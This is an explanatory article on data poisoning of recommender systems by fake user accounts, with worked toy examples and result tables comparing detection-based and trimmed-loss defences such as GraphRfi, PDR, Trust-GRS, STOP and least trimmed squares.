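# Specific and general defences against data poisoning in recommender systems

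## How poisoning works and what makes a defence general

A recommender system is software that picks out, from a large catalogue of films, products, songs or news stories, the few that a particular user will probably like. YouTube, Netflix and Amazon all run such systems, which learn mostly from what people rate, click, watch and buy. Almost anyone can open an account, so almost anyone can add to the data. Data poisoning means changing a model's training data in order to change what the model later does. Against recommender systems, attackers mostly do this by adding fake users: accounts whose ratings or clicks the attacker has chosen to mislead the recommender. (Older papers call them shilling profiles.)

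The usual motive for poisoning is money. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that pay crowds of people a small fee per rating to promote their own products or demote a competitor's. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 BBC report that false comments on review sites could affect £23 billion of British consumer spending. That figure concerns reviews that people read directly, so it is evidence of the incentive but not of how often anyone poisons a recommender.

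Some defences suit only one kind of model, some stop only one kind of attack, and a few aim to work for any model and any attack. How widely a defence applies depends on what the model computes and where a fake user enters the computation.

### Predicting ratings from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering is a family of methods that recommend items to a user based on other users' past behaviour, without using descriptions of the items. Its input is the user-item matrix, which has a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell is for that user's rating of that item, and nearly all the cells are empty because no user has tried more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The system estimates the missing ratings and shows each user a top-K list, which contains the K items with the highest estimates among those the user has not rated.

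Matrix factorisation (MF) makes the estimates by learning a short vector of numbers, also known as an embedding, for every user and every item. To predict a user's rating of an item, the system multiplies their two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, suggest 20 to 100 numbers per vector. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, but some turn out to have one. When Koren and his co-authors factorised ratings from Netflix, the first number placed films on a scale from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads. Factorisation models made up most of the more than 100 predictors in their winning entries for the Netflix Prize, a public contest in rating prediction.

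Training means finding the vectors that make this quantity as small as possible, where r is a known rating, p the user's vector and q the item's:

the sum over all known ratings of (r − p·q)², plus λ times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in all the vectors

The squared-error term penalises wrong predictions. The term with λ, a constant the designer picks, keeps the vectors small so that the model does not fit the few known ratings too closely and predict the unknown ones badly.

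In a toy example, each vector holds a single number, and ratings are counted as stars above or below three, so five stars is +2 and two stars is −1. Training on other films has given Ana the number 2 and Ben the number 1, and both have given a certain film two stars. With their numbers held fixed and λ set to 1, the film's number q is the value that minimises (−1 − 2q)² + (−1 − q)² + q², which is −0.5. The prediction for Ana is 2 × (−0.5) = −1, which matches her rating. For Ben it is −0.5, half a star too high. Dan, whose number is also 1, has not rated the film. The system predicts −0.5 for him, or 2.5 stars, and will probably leave the film off his list. In one common training method, the system next holds the films' numbers fixed and refits the users' numbers, then alternates between the two steps until the numbers barely change.

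Clicks need different handling from ratings. A rating can be negative, but a click or purchase only signals interest, and a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that training a model to output 1 for every clicked item and 0 for all the rest is a problem, because the rest includes everything the system might later recommend, and a flexible enough model would learn to score all of it at zero. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), is a loss function, meaning the quantity that training minimises. For each user, it takes one clicked item and one unclicked item and pushes the clicked item's score above the other's. The difference between the scores sets the probability that the user prefers the clicked item: equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Rendle's group used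 this loss to train both MF and a nearest-neighbour model, so "trained with BPR" does not specify which model was used.

Several other models recur in the literature on poisoning.

- Item-based similarity needs no vectors. It predicts a user's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, say, from the user's ratings of the films that most resemble it in who liked them.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. Sedhain, Menon and colleagues (2015), in *AutoRec*, feed it an item's known ratings and read off the missing ones from the reconstruction.
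- CDAE, the collaborative denoising autoencoder, learns to restore a user's click history after some of it has been deleted at random.
- LightGCN, a graph model from He, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, draws a line between every user and every item that the user has chosen. It repeatedly replaces each embedding with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings, averages the results of all the rounds, and scores items with the same product of vectors as MF.

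These differences matter for defences. The best-performing version of AutoRec learns embeddings for items but not for users, so a defence that inspects user embeddings cannot be applied to it. A defence that alters embeddings during training cannot be used with plain item-based similarity, which learns no embeddings. In LightGCN, a fake user is another node in the graph, and its clicks directly affect the embeddings of the items it clicked and, one step later, those of the users who chose those items.

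### What one fake user can do

If the producer of the film in the toy example registers a fake user who rates other films much as Ana does, training gives that user the number 2. The fake user also gives the producer's film five stars, which adds the term (2 − 2q)² to the quantity to minimise and moves the film's number from −0.5 to 0.1.

| User | Learned number | Own rating of the film | Prediction before | Prediction after |
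|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 stars | 2.0 stars | 3.2 stars |
| Ben | 1 | 2 stars | 2.5 stars | 3.1 stars |
| Dan | 1 | none | 2.5 stars | 3.1 stars |
| Cal | −1 | none | 3.5 stars | 2.9 stars |

Dan's prediction has gone up by more than half a star although nobody touched Dan's account. Cal, whose tastes run the other way, now gets a lower prediction, so a fake user who resembles one group can lower the film's predictions for another. Practical versions of MF usually add a term for how well liked each item is overall, and through that term a high fake rating raises the film's predictions for everybody. The damage also depends heavily on how many genuine ratings the film already has, so obscure items are much easier to manipulate than famous ones. With a hundred users like Ana and a hundred like Ben, all giving two stars, the same fake account would shift the film's number only from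 −0.599 to −0.586.

The earliest attacks used fixed templates for the fake profiles. In a random attack, each fake user gives an extreme rating to the target item (the item an attacker wants recommended more or less often) and hides it by giving randomly chosen other items ratings scattered around the overall average. An average attack scatters them around each item's own average, which looks more natural but requires the attacker to know more. A bandwagon attack adds ratings of very popular items, so that the fake users share some history with many real users. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that all such templates are static, so a defender who has worked out the pattern can look for it.

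*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to replace the template with an optimisation problem for factorisation models. Its attacker looks for the fake ratings that will best serve a goal after the recommender has retrained on the real and fake data together. This nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary training, and the outer one adjusts the fake ratings according to the model that training would produce. The attacker can add fake users only up to a set fraction of the genuine ones, each fake user can rate only so many items, and every rating must stay within the permitted scale.

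Attackers' goals vary. In what Li's group call an availability attack, the attacker tries to change the predictions for unrated items as much as possible, which makes the whole service worse. An integrity attack raises or lowers the predicted ratings of chosen items. The attacker can also combine the two, for example by raising the predicted ratings of chosen items while changing other predictions as little as possible, so that the operator is less likely to notice.

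The difficult step is working out how a trained model would shift if one fake rating changed slightly, since retraining for every possibility would take far too long. Li and colleagues instead used the equations that must hold once training has finished. In the toy example, those equations make the film's number a fraction with twice the fake user's rating in the numerator and 10 in the denominator, so each extra star from the fake account adds 0.2 to the film's number. The paper derives the equivalent for full vectors, using the simplifying assumption that the genuine users' vectors don't change.

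Li and colleagues tested their attacks on MovieLens, a public set of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people. The optimised profiles raised prediction error more than random ones did, and were better at moving the rating of a single film. However, each fake user rated films picked uniformly at random, which real people do not do, and a simple statistical test on the choice of films told the fake users from real ones (p < 0.05). A second version therefore balanced damage against resemblance to genuine users. It did slightly less harm, and the same test could no longer separate its profiles from real ones (p around 0.7). The profiles might still be detectable by other means, since one test of which films people rate is a weak detector. But the result suggests that attackers can disguise fake users while losing little of the attack's effect, which is a problem for any defence that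 depends on fake users looking odd.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

Li assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the algorithm, its settings and all the genuine ratings. Li justifies this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, and adds that insiders leak information. A black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the data, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Wang and colleagues consider the black-box case normal in practice. A black-box attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the unknown real one, optimise the fake users against it, and hope that the attack transfers to the real system.

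A white-box attacker may know exactly how the recommender works and still design the fake users as though nobody were filtering the data. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and plans around it. A defence that holds against ordinary white-box attacks may still fail against adaptive ones, so it matters which kind an experiment used.

Nguyen and colleagues divide the attacker's budget into attack size, the number of fake users, and profile size, the number of items each one rates. Fake users typically make up 1 to 5 per cent of the user base. These percentages can mislead a little. On MovieLens, 1 per cent would be about 1,380 accounts, which is plausible for a determined seller, but on a service with 100 million users it would be a million. A defence that copes with 1 per cent on a small research dataset may encounter a much smaller share in practice, perhaps aimed at an item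 with hardly any genuine ratings.

The standard measure of a promotion attack is the target hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose top-K list contains a target item. If 300 out of 10,000 genuine users have the target in their top ten, the ratio at K = 10 is 3 per cent. A lower ratio means a better defence, except in a demotion attack, which tries to push an item out of users' lists, where a higher ratio is better. The ratio should be compared with its value without an attack, because a decent film will appear on some lists anyway, and a defence that drives its ratio to zero also removes those legitimate recommendations.

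Researchers also measure accuracy, because a recommender that showed everyone random items would resist poisoning very well but be useless. They hide some of each user's real choices before training and check whether the system recommends them. Recall at K is the fraction of a user's hidden items that appear in the top-K list. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit to hidden items nearer the top. A hidden item in position n earns 1/log₂(n + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total. For example, if a user has two hidden items and only one appears in a list of five, in third place, recall is 1/2. That item earns 1/log₂4 = 0.5, a perfect list would earn 1 + 0.63, and NDCG is about 0.31. A fair comparison measures accuracy with and without the defence, on clean data as well as under attack, because most operators are not under attack most of the time and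 the defence can reduce accuracy even then.

### General across models, general across attacks

A defence can be general in two largely unrelated ways. It is model-agnostic if it can be used with different kinds of recommender model without redesign. It is attack-agnostic if its design assumes nothing about how the fake users behave or which items they target. Papers often claim "generality" based on one of these properties, and readers can easily assume the defence has both.

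A formal definition of robustness helps to separate generality across attacks from generality across models. Zhang and colleagues count a recommender as robust if its performance on test data changes by no more than a set tolerance under *every* alteration of the training data up to a set size. This is the strongest form of generality across attacks. But the definition applies to one model at a time, so a proof that MF trained in a certain way satisfies it would not show that LightGCN does. The definition also depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is Recall or NDCG averaged over all items, an attack that promotes one obscure product to thousands of people might barely change it, and the system would count as robust even though the attack had succeeded.

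A defence can generalise across attacks without generalising across recommender models, or the reverse. A classifier that learns from labelled examples of bandwagon profiles and takes LightGCN's user embeddings as input does neither, because it is trained on one attack and needs one model's embeddings. PCA detection searches the rating data for groups of profiles whose ratings vary together suspiciously closely and removes them before training. Any model can use the cleaned data, but the method depends on assumptions about what fake users look like. Least trimmed squares changes the squared-error sum of matrix factorisation so that the worst-fitting ratings do not count. It needs no template of an attack, but it does need a model with such a sum to trim. Bagging, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible defence, trains many copies of a recommender on random samples of the data and combines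 their answers, so that any one fake user reaches only some of the copies. It can be applied to any model, and the reasoning is the same whatever the fake users rate.

| | Relies on a picture of the fake users | Needs no such picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to one kind of model | Bandwagon classifier on LightGCN embeddings | Least trimmed squares in matrix factorisation |
| Usable with many models | PCA detection | Bagging |

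The defences in the right-hand column still make assumptions. Least trimmed squares works only if the poisoned ratings are among those that fit the model badly, and bagging works only if the fake users are few enough to miss most of the samples. These assumptions concern the data as a whole, though, and an attacker cannot break them merely by switching from one attack template to another.

The table also classifies defences by their design, not by how well they work. Evidence of how well they work can be weaker than it looks, because attack-agnostic defences are usually tested against only a handful of attacks, and attacks differ a good deal in what they exploit. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists some built for matrix factorisation, others for neighbourhood methods and others for graph models. Random, average and bandwagon attacks all build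 profiles from fixed templates, so success against them is a weak basis for predicting how a defence will perform against an optimised attack. The range of recommender models tested matters too. MF and LightGCN both score items by multiplying a user vector by an item vector, and researchers often train both with BPR, so testing a defence on these two is a narrower test than also including an autoencoder or item-based similarity.

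## Detecting fake users before or during training

The most direct defence against fake users is to detect them. A detector that removes them from the rating data before training works with any recommender model, but seldom against every type of attack, because attackers can create fake users that don't match the patterns it detects.

Early detectors learned to recognise fake users from examples of known attacks. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that they needed a lot of training data and had low precision, meaning many of the accounts they flagged were genuine. Mehta proposed unsupervised methods, which use no labels and look for statistical oddities in the ratings.

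### Profiles that follow nobody's taste

The best known of these methods uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. In rating data, these patterns are shared tastes, such as liking art films and disliking action films. Mehta and Nejdl (2009) apply PCA to users in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*.

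1. Rescale each user's ratings to have a mean of zero and the same spread, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters.
2. Compute the covariance of every pair of users. It is positive if they like the same items, negative if their tastes are opposed and near zero if their tastes are unrelated.
3. Extract the leading principal components of the resulting table. Each component gives every user a weight, which is far from zero if the user follows or opposes that pattern of taste.
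4. Square each user's weights on the first few components and add them up.
5. Flag the users with the smallest totals, up to a number that the operator has chosen.

A toy example with five users and four films needs only one component:

| User | Film 1 (target) | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Finn | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 |
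| Gus | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Fake user A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fake user B | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Eva and Finn have the same taste and Gus has the opposite taste, so only these three users have nonzero weights in the leading component. The fake users agree about the target film, but their arbitrary ratings of other films cancel out that agreement. Their covariance with every other user is therefore zero, and the method flags them.

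The method relies on a pattern in early attack templates. Random and average attacks scatter their filler ratings around a mean, so the fake users in a batch are all generated the same way and their ratings reflect no real preferences. The method gives these users weights near zero. But a fake user who copies a genuine user's ratings gets the same weight as that user and escapes detection, while a genuine user with unusual tastes can get a weight near zero and be flagged. The method also flags however many users the operator specifies, so if the data contains no fake users, every user it flags is genuine.

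PCA detection does badly against modern attacks, which learn or optimise their ratings. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a step before training LightGCN, using 12 such attacks on three datasets. At best it cut the targets' hit ratio by about a quarter, and in several cases the ratio rose slightly. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) suggests a reason. Its plots of fake users from several attacks often show them mixed in among normal users. Rating data is so sparse that the embedding space has large gaps, which attackers can exploit.

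### GraphRfi: reducing a suspect's influence

*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen Hung and colleagues, 2020) calls deleting suspected fake users "mistake-prone", because detectors aim to catch as many fraudsters as possible and catch some genuine users too. The paper's system, GraphRfi, keeps everyone's ratings but gives less weight to those of suspicious users. It trains a fraud detector and a graph recommender together, each using the other's output.

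The recommender builds a user's embedding from the items the user has rated, much as LightGCN does, but starts from a list of behavioural features. These include the number of products rated, how skewed the ratings are, the days between the first and last rating, the votes that readers gave the user's reviews and the length of the username. The detector is a neural version of a random forest, with five small decision trees. It takes the finished embedding and the recommender's average squared error in predicting the user's ratings, on the theory that genuine users are more predictable than fraudsters. It outputs the probability that the user is a fraudster.

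Training minimises this quantity, where r is a known rating, r̂ the prediction and P the detector's probability that the person who gave the rating is genuine:

the average over all known ratings of P × (r − r̂)², plus λ times the detector's classification error

Without the detector, the film producer's fake account raised Dan's prediction from 2.5 stars to 3.1. If the detector is 90 per cent sure that the account is fake, P is 0.1, the film's number is −0.41 instead of 0.1, and Dan's prediction is 2.6 stars. The attack nearly fails, even though the fake rating is still in the data.

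Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on Yelp reviews and on Amazon film and television reviews, with 30 per cent fraudsters in each dataset. They trained the detector on 80 per cent of the labelled users. Among the remaining users, it caught more than 98 per cent of the fraudsters, and at least 96 per cent of the users it flagged were fraudsters. These results held for the fraudsters' original ratings and for versions rewritten to imitate random, average and hate attacks. (A hate attack gives the target the lowest rating and everything else the highest.) On Yelp, the recommender's rating error was 0.8 per cent lower than plain MF's when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5 per cent lower when it contained all of them.

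The Amazon result is less impressive than it looks. A user counts as a fraudster if less than 30 per cent of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", which may only mean that the user writes bad reviews. The ratio of helpful votes is also one of the detector's input features, so the detector could do well by relying on that ratio alone. The robustness tests measured average rating error, not the target hit ratio.

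### How wrong labels defeat GraphRfi

GraphRfi needs labels showing which of its training users are fraudsters. Lai, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) that an operator under attack seldom has such labels. At best, the operator can first run an existing detector, then label the accounts it catches as fake and the rest as normal. In most of their experiments, this first pass catches 30 per cent of the attacker's accounts, so the other 70 per cent enter training labelled as normal.

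Lai and colleagues then tracked the fraud probabilities that the detector assigned to different users during training. Fake users with the correct label kept high probabilities, while those of mislabelled fake users fell steadily until they were close to those of genuine users. This happens because a supervised detector learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. If the producer's account is mislabelled and its fraud probability falls to 10 per cent, P is 0.9 and Dan's prediction returns to 3.1 stars.

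To exploit this weakness they built an attack called MetaC. Like the attack by Li's group, it is a white-box attack that nests one optimisation inside another, but it works on graph models as well as MF and chooses which items to rate as well as how many stars to give. At the start, every fake user is connected to every item. MetaC represents each rating as five probabilities, one for each number of stars, because the optimisation needs quantities that can change smoothly. It trains the recommender for 100 steps, estimates how small changes in the probabilities would have moved the targets up people's rankings, adjusts the probabilities in that direction and repeats. At the end, each fake user keeps only the 15 ratings with the highest probabilities.

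Against undefended MF on YelpCHI, a set of Chicago restaurant and hotel reviews, MetaC raised the hit ratio of five random targets at K = 50 from 39 to 93 per cent. The fake users were 1 per cent of the user base. A random attack of the same size reached 68 per cent. YelpCHI has only 201 items, so a list of 50 covers a quarter of the catalogue and even a crude attack does well. The gap was much wider on an Amazon dataset with 71,187 items, where MetaC raised the hit ratio from 20 to 96 per cent and the random attack raised it only to 42. MetaC also outperformed every other attack tested against GraphRfi itself.

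### PDR: labels that can change

Lai and colleagues' replacement, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), treats each label as a piece of evidence that may be wrong. A user with the label "fake" starts with a 99 per cent prior probability of being fake, and a user with the label "normal" starts with 20 per cent. A neural network then estimates a new probability from the user's embedding. Its loss is

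q × log(Q / p), added up over both labels and all users

where q is the network's probability that the user belongs under the label, p is the prior, and Q is the sum of q for that label over all users. Leaving Q aside, declaring a user normal against a "fake" label adds log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, to the loss. Declaring a user fake against a "normal" label adds only log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If a mislabelled fake user has an embedding much like those of the known fakes, the network can therefore overrule the label fairly cheaply. In GraphRfi the penalty for contradicting a label has no upper limit.

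PDR also updates the priors during training whenever the network is confident. If a user's prior is 0.2 and the network's estimate is 0.9, the new prior is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235, and later rounds can raise it further. Like GraphRfi, PDR weights each user's ratings by the network's probability that the user is genuine.

PDR can use the embeddings that a graph recommender already has. MF has no graph network, so Lai and colleagues add a small one that runs on the rating data and weights MF's squared errors. The same method should work for any recommender whose loss is a sum over users' ratings. Plain item-based similarity has no such loss, so it would need a different way to use the weights.

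The next table gives the targets' hit ratios at K = 10 for MF with 1 per cent fake users. PoisonT is an earlier attack designed for MF. "Fixed labels" is PDR's detector trained as in GraphRfi, without the uncertainty.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpCHI, PoisonT | 21.4% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 21.4% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
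| Amazon, PoisonT | 18.3% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Amazon, MetaC | 18.3% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |

PDR has the best result in every row, but on YelpCHI most of the benefit comes simply from weighting users, and uncertain labels add about three points against MetaC. On Amazon, PDR nearly neutralises PoisonT but does little against MetaC. It did hold MetaC to 19.9 per cent when fake users were only 0.3 per cent of the total. Lai and colleagues plot the results for GraphRfi but don't tabulate them. PDR again had the lowest hit ratios, and its advantage was larger in larger attacks.

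Lai and colleagues also tried deleting the fake users that the first pass caught. This sometimes left GraphRfi worse off than no extra defence, because the deleted accounts were the detector's best training examples. Neither test shows how PDR would fare against an adaptive attacker, since they optimised MetaC against GraphRfi and plain MF, not PDR. They also did not measure how much accuracy genuine users lose.

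### Trust-GRS: fake data is learned first

Trust-GRS uses no labels. Mu and colleagues trained LightGCN on data from Douban, a Chinese review site, which they had poisoned with nine attacks. In all nine, the loss fell faster on the fake data than on the genuine data early in training. They guess that this happens because fake users are few and resemble one another.

Their first idea was to train for five epochs (passes through the data), delete the data with the lowest loss and start again. It worked badly. The lowest 0.5 per cent was entirely fake, but 18 per cent of the lowest 5 per cent and 35 per cent of the lowest 10 per cent were genuine. Deleting more data reduced the recommender's performance by up to 41 per cent, and the targets still appeared in people's lists because some fake users remained.

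So Trust-GRS deletes no users and uses the lowest 0.5 per cent only as a clue to what the attacker is promoting. It scores items by how these users' choices overlap, using PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Items that many of these users chose score near 1. Any item above a threshold, 0.6 in the main tests, counts as fake. A user's probability of being fake is the average over the items the user has chosen, so fake users outside the original 0.5 per cent also come under suspicion.

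The second stage retrains the recommender with these probabilities. When the graph model combines the embeddings of a node's neighbours, it multiplies each one by the probability that the neighbour is genuine. Trust-GRS also changes contrastive learning, an extra training goal in several newer graph models that keeps two slightly altered versions of the same user close together and pushes different users apart. This spreads out the embeddings, which makes it easier for a promoted item to reach many people's lists. Trust-GRS multiplies the similarity of each pair of users by a·b + β|a − b|, where a and b are their probabilities of being genuine. With β = 10, the factor is 1 for two genuine users, 10 for a genuine and a fake user, and 0 for two fakes, so training pushes fake users away from genuine ones.

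Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS on three datasets, using LightGCN against 12 attacks and four contrastive graph models against the two strongest of those attacks. With the defence, the targets' hit ratio at K = 50 was zero in every case. The attacks had little effect on LightGCN even without it, as 5 per cent fake users put the targets into at most 1.3 per cent of lists and usually about 0.2 per cent. The results on the contrastive models are stronger evidence that the defence works, because the undefended hit ratio there reached 9.5 per cent.

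Trust-GRS needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that fake users share targets and that there are enough of them. If 0.1 per cent of all users are fake, at least four fifths of the 0.5 per cent with the lowest loss must be genuine, and the items this group shares will mostly be ordinary popular ones. An attacker could also design fake data that the model learns more slowly. Mu and colleagues propose, as future work, attacks that reduce the difference between real and fake data. The second stage changes the internals of a graph model, so Trust-GRS cannot be used with MF or item-based similarity without modification.

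### STOP: very small attacks

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attackers who register few accounts and closely imitate genuine users. *Meet trick with trick* (2025) presents another detector for such attacks and notes that even finding the target items is difficult, which is a problem for approaches like Trust-GRS's.

Feng's detector, STOP, uses only rating data, so an operator can put it in front of any recommender. It describes each user by activity, average rating, ratings of popular and unpopular items, and how far their ratings depart from other people's. It links users who have rated at least ten of the same items. It then discards the users who seem least relevant to an attack, such as newcomers and people with niche tastes, so that the few fake users make up a larger share of those left. Performance became stable only when it discarded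 about 65 per cent of users. Further steps remove links that look coincidental and separate long-standing patterns of shared ratings from short-lived ones, which may be a coordinated push. Finally, STOP maps the remaining users to points in space and draws two spheres around a common centre. It treats points between the spheres as normal and flags those inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one.

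Feng and colleagues tested STOP on three datasets against random attacks, bandwagon attacks and five more sophisticated ones, with fake users making up between 0.35 and 1.65 per cent of all users. It caught at least 97 per cent of the fake users in every setting but one, and never flagged more than 1 per cent of genuine users. In the exception, where there were about six fake users on a small film site, it caught 71 per cent.

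When the attacks were even smaller, with three fake users on Douban (0.1 per cent), STOP found none of those users in four of the attacks, including the simple random and bandwagon ones. Feng and colleagues argue that such tiny attacks do little harm, but they base this on the recommender's overall accuracy, not on how many people saw the target item.

The paper also acknowledges that STOP covers only attacks with a single target, that the user screening depends on prior knowledge of what abnormal data looks like, and that the tests assume the original datasets contained no fake users. STOP also requires a lot of computation because it compares every user with every other. A service with 100 million users would need 10 quadrillion comparisons unless it took shortcuts.

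### What false alarms cost genuine users

Most of these detectors look precise partly because researchers test them on data with many fraudsters. On the Amazon data, GraphRfi caught 98.6 per cent of fraudsters, and 96.7 per cent of the users it flagged were fraudsters, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of genuine users. That is a minor problem when 30 per cent of users are fraudsters. But on a site with 10,000 users, of whom 100 are fake, GraphRfi would catch 99 fake users and wrongly flag about 140 genuine ones at the same error rates.

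False alarm rates vary considerably in Feng and colleagues' comparison of detectors. CNN-BAG, which combines 15 neural networks, caught all 100 fake users in a random attack on MovieLens data, but also flagged 12.5 per cent (about 740) of the 5,950 genuine users. STOP caught the same 100 with almost no false alarms. At worst, it flagged about 60 genuine users, in an optimised attack of the same size on the same data.

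Reducing the weight of suspected fakes is gentler than deleting them, but it can still make recommendations worse. When Mu and colleagues lowered the threshold at which Trust-GRS treats an item as fake, recommendation performance fell by up to 31 per cent under the strongest attack, because more genuine items and users came under suspicion. They report little effect on clean data at their normal settings. However, the rescaling always gives at least one item a score of 1, so even without an attack, a genuine product is treated as fraudulent. The seller would probably notice, but the effect would hardly show in an average over the whole catalogue.

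It can also be hard to tell whether a flagged user is really fake. Feng and colleagues ran STOP on real Amazon book reviews with no known attack, and it flagged 11 users. One had rated 22 books and given 14 of them the top rating, often with short comments such as "I like this book". The user's only low rating came with the remark "Wish for a better ending". Feng and colleagues read the contrast in style as a sign of manipulation, but many ordinary readers also write this way. They accept that such patterns can have innocent explanations, and advise checking platform logs and other evidence before deciding.

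## Trimmed and robust losses for matrix factorisation

An operator can change how training treats any rating that the model fits poorly, instead of deciding which users are fake. These defences don't need a template of an attack, but researchers developed most of them for matrix factorisation.

Trimmed and robust losses address a weakness of squared error. A rating one star away from the model's prediction adds 1 to the training loss, while a rating three stars away adds 9, so a few extreme ratings can greatly change the user and item vectors. Statisticians have proposed less sensitive alternatives since the 1960s, as Cheng and Hurley note in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (2010).

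### Limiting or dropping large errors

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, tried M-estimators, which replace the square with a function that grows more slowly once the error e is large. In a common example, the Huber loss, the designer picks a threshold c, and each rating contributes

e² if |e| ≤ c, and 2c|e| − c² otherwise

An extreme rating still affects the vectors, but no more than a rating at the threshold does. M-estimators added no significant stability, although the new algorithm could recommend more accurately than existing ones.

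Cheng and Hurley's method, least trimmed squares, ignores the worst-fitting ratings altogether. Out of n known ratings, training uses only the h that fit best and minimises

the sum of the h smallest values of (r − p·q)²

usually with the λ term that keeps the vectors small. Which ratings fit best depends on the vectors, and the vectors depend on which ratings training uses, so the algorithm alternates between the two.

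1. Start with some vectors, such as those from an ordinary fit.
2. Compute the error on every known rating, including any that the last round ignored.
3. Rank all the ratings in the dataset together and keep the h with the smallest errors.
4. Adjust the vectors to fit the kept ratings, using gradient descent (many small steps that each reduce the error).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the vectors settle.

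The toy example with Ana, Ben and Dan shows how these methods can succeed or fail. The table gives Dan's predicted rating of the film in stars, with the users' numbers held fixed, λ set to 1 and a Huber threshold of one star. Trimming starts from the ordinary fit and drops one rating.

| Fake users | Squared error | Huber loss | Trimming one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
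| 2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

With one fake user, the ordinary fit misses the fake rating by 1.8 stars, Ana's by 1.2 and Ben's by 1.1. Trimming drops the fake rating, and the prediction for Dan returns to 2.5. With two fake users, the ordinary fit moves so far towards the fake ratings that Ana's rating has the largest error, at 1.7 stars. Trimming then drops Ana's rating, and the prediction for Dan is higher than with no defence. The Huber loss also backfires, because it limits the influence of outliers, which are now Ana's and Ben's ratings. Trimming also does slight harm when there is no attack, because it always discards n − h ratings.

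Cheng and Hurley report that least trimmed squares was more robust than squared error and M-estimators, and more accurate than earlier robust recommenders. Later tests are less favourable.

### Targets with few genuine ratings

Unpopular targets are hard to protect, as an example with one item and no vectors shows. Suppose a film has 5 honest ratings of two stars, and an attacker adds 30 fake ratings of five stars. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, (5 × 2 + 30 × 5) / 35 = 4.57. The honest ratings are 2.57 stars away from it and the fake ones only 0.43, so trimming the largest errors removes honest ratings first. Trimming five ratings removes all the honest ones and raises the mean to 5. If 1,000 people had given the film two stars, the same attack would raise the mean only to 2.09. The fake ratings would then be 2.91 stars away, and trimming would remove them first.

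In a real factorisation, each user's other ratings also affect the predictions. But ranking all the ratings in the dataset together does not solve the problem. Typical errors are around one star, so an honest rating with an error of 2.57 would be among the worst-fitting in the dataset, and even light trimming would probably remove it.

*Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013), a student project, tested a variant of least trimmed squares on the dataset Cheng and Hurley had used, a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users. The variant trims each user's and each film's ratings separately and refits the user and film vectors in turn. The project ran average attacks on four randomly chosen films, with each fake user rating 3 per cent of the catalogue. It measured prediction shift, the average change in a target's predicted rating among people who have not rated it. The next table gives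 the shift in stars.

| Fake users | No trimming | 20% trimmed | 30% trimmed | 40% trimmed | 50% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Trimming a fifth of the ratings helped against large attacks but not against the smallest. Trimming half worked best against small attacks, and trimming 40 per cent sometimes did slightly worse than no defence. The project suggests that once there are enough fake users, the model may treat them as the real ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because moderate trimming worked best against the 10 per cent attack. That attack adds 604 ratings to a film, and the average film in this dataset has about 270, so by the one-item arithmetic trimming should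 usually backfire. With only four targets, some of the pattern may be chance.

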